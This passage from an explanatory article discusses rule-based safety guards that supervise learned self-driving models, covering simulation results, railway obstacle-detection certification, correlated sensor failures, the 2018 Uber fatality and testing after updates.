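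In the first run, three scenes that had earned a full score without the guard ended in an at-fault collision when the guard was used. The guard may not have caused all three, because two runs of the same driver without a guard gave different scores in 38 scenes.

The researchers tuned the guard's limits on recordings from the same 150 scenes, so it may do worse on new ones. An early version would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. But it also braked in 29 of 46 drives that needed no intervention, mostly for cars parked at the kerb, so the researchers narrowed the area the guard checks. In the first run, six of the 12 remaining collisions involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered this area too late or not at all.

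The guard's braking formula is as easy to check as any other threshold, but its object detector is a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. The guard estimates distance from where the bottom of an object appears in the image, assuming a flat road. Evidence about the detector can remain valid if an update changes only the learned driver, but not if it changes the detector.

### A freight train with one learned component

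Railway engineers have worked out in more detail how to certify such a division. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) examine freight trains that run without staff on open track. They argue that existing railway standards can cover most of the train's control system, including the central unit that decides when to brake. The unit follows fixed rules. It slows the train when an obstacle is far away, in case the obstacle moves. If the obstacle stays, the unit stops the train, using the emergency brakes if the normal ones are too weak.

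Obstacle detection needs newer standards because it may use neural networks. Peleska and colleagues apply UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, together with ISO 21448. Their general design also uses learned components to read signals and recognise landmarks, and those would need to be assessed the same way.

Each obstacle detector has two channels with separate sensors and different recognition methods. One might use a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If both detect an obstacle but measure different distances, the detector passes on the shorter one. If their results keep differing on whether there is an obstacle, the detector reports a failure, and the train switches to a more restricted mode or stops.

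The target for a driverless train's obstacle detector is at most one undetected obstacle per 10 million hours. Demonstrating this directly would require a single train to run for about 3,400 years without a failure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) instead calculates the failure rate for three independent two-channel detectors whose results must agree. Peleska and colleagues conclude that such a system can meet the target with cameras alone at up to 120 km/h, but they considered certification of driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible at the time.

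This is a design study, not a certified train, and its approach applies only partly to cars. Stopping a train is nearly always safe because the signalling system already keeps other trains off the track, but a car that stops in a motorway lane whenever its detectors disagree creates a new hazard.

### When the driver and the guard fail together

The train calculation and the earlier example of one crash per 10 million kilometres both depend on errors being independent. Suppose the driver causes an emergency every 100,000 kilometres because it misses pedestrians in dark clothes, and the guard misses half of the same pedestrians. The car then crashes once every 200,000 kilometres, 50 times as often as calculated. A guard that missed none of 300 randomly chosen emergencies might still have this weakness if few of them involved pedestrians in dark clothes.

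In AlpaSim, the driver and the guard use different networks but the same front camera, so glare or dirt could affect both. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, by Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), is even less independent, because it takes most of its information from the driver's network. In simulated drives on unfamiliar routes, this guard cut the share with a pedestrian collision from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent. But retraining the driver changes the guard's inputs, so those results don't carry over to the new version, even if nobody edits the guard.

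Separate sensors are the best way to address this problem. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard also brakes for any solid object that the radar detects on the planned path. In one test, the learned driver accelerated towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard braked.

Wan and colleagues prove why better software cannot replace a missing sensor. Consider two situations that require different actions, such as an open road and a wall painted to look like one. For any guard,

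chance of wrongly driving on + chance of wrongly braking + *δ* ≥ 1

where *δ* measures how different the sensor data from the two situations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the camera images are almost the same, with *δ* = 0.1, a guard that drives into the wall at most 1 per cent of the time must brake on the open road at least 89 per cent of the time. Radar data can make *δ* much larger, because a wall reflects radio waves and an open road does not.

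Even separate sensors can fail together in a storm. Peleska and colleagues expect the train to detect this because the data from both sensors deteriorate at almost the same time. A car could likewise slow down to suit its remaining detection range. Developers would have to test this by disturbing the sensors directly. Bansal and colleagues deleted objects from the network's output but left the simulated lidar working, so their simulations could not reveal a shared sensor fault.

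### Steering errors and unnecessary braking

Braking does little to help a car that is steering off the road. In the first AlpaSim run with the guard, leaving the road or the route accounted for about 64 per cent of the lost points. The guard probably did not cause most of these failures, since only three of the 27 scenes in which the car left the road involved hard braking in the last three seconds.

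Hiratsuka and colleagues considered but did not use a second guard that would intervene when the car was too far from the centre of its route. With a limit of one metre, it would have given at least one second's warning in 19 of 38 steering failures, but it would also have intervened in 30 of 70 faultless drives. Distance from the route separates good driving from bad much less clearly than the deceleration needed to avoid a collision does.

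A guard also adds its own false activations to the driver's. In Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, adding a guard raised the share of unfamiliar routes on which the car drove too slowly from 72 to 92 per cent, but the share completed cleanly still rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent. On familiar routes, where the driver needed less help, the share completed cleanly fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. The case for a guard therefore weakens as the driver improves, unless developers also reduce the guard's false activations.

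### A new driver with an old guard

A guard tuned to one learned driver may work poorly with another. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set limits by hand on speed, position and time to correct failures they had seen in a learned parking system. The success rate in their simulator rose from 85 to 98 per cent. A retrained system could fail in ways these limits do not cover.

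Updating the learned driver can also change how often emergencies occur. Suppose a guard fails in 10 per cent of emergencies and the old driver causes one every 100,000 kilometres. If the new driver causes one every 20,000 kilometres, the car crashes every 200,000 kilometres instead of every million, even though the guard works as well as before.

The guard and the driver can also interfere with each other. In AlpaSim, the driver's plan specifies where the car should be at each moment. After the guard brakes, the car is behind schedule, and following the old plan would make it accelerate hard towards the obstacle. Hiratsuka and colleagues therefore make the car hold its speed briefly and request a new plan. A driver that takes longer to replan might need a different solution.

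Such conflicts can tempt developers to switch the guard off. In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", and relied on the person in the driving seat to intervene.

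According to Streetsblog USA (2019), Uber said that Volvo had designed its braking system for a human driver and that the system was incompatible with Uber's own. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety, though this does not prove that the system would have prevented the death. Uber's explanation shows that a separate braking function has to work with the driver it supervises.

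Developers can deal with most of these problems by testing the driver and the guard together after every update to either. They can run the old and new drivers through the same simulated scenes with the guard on, and count collisions of every kind, including those from behind. They should also run both drivers with the guard off, because a good guard can hide a regression in the driver. If the new driver has twice as many collisions without the guard but the same number with it, the car now depends more on the guard and is more likely to crash if the guard fails.
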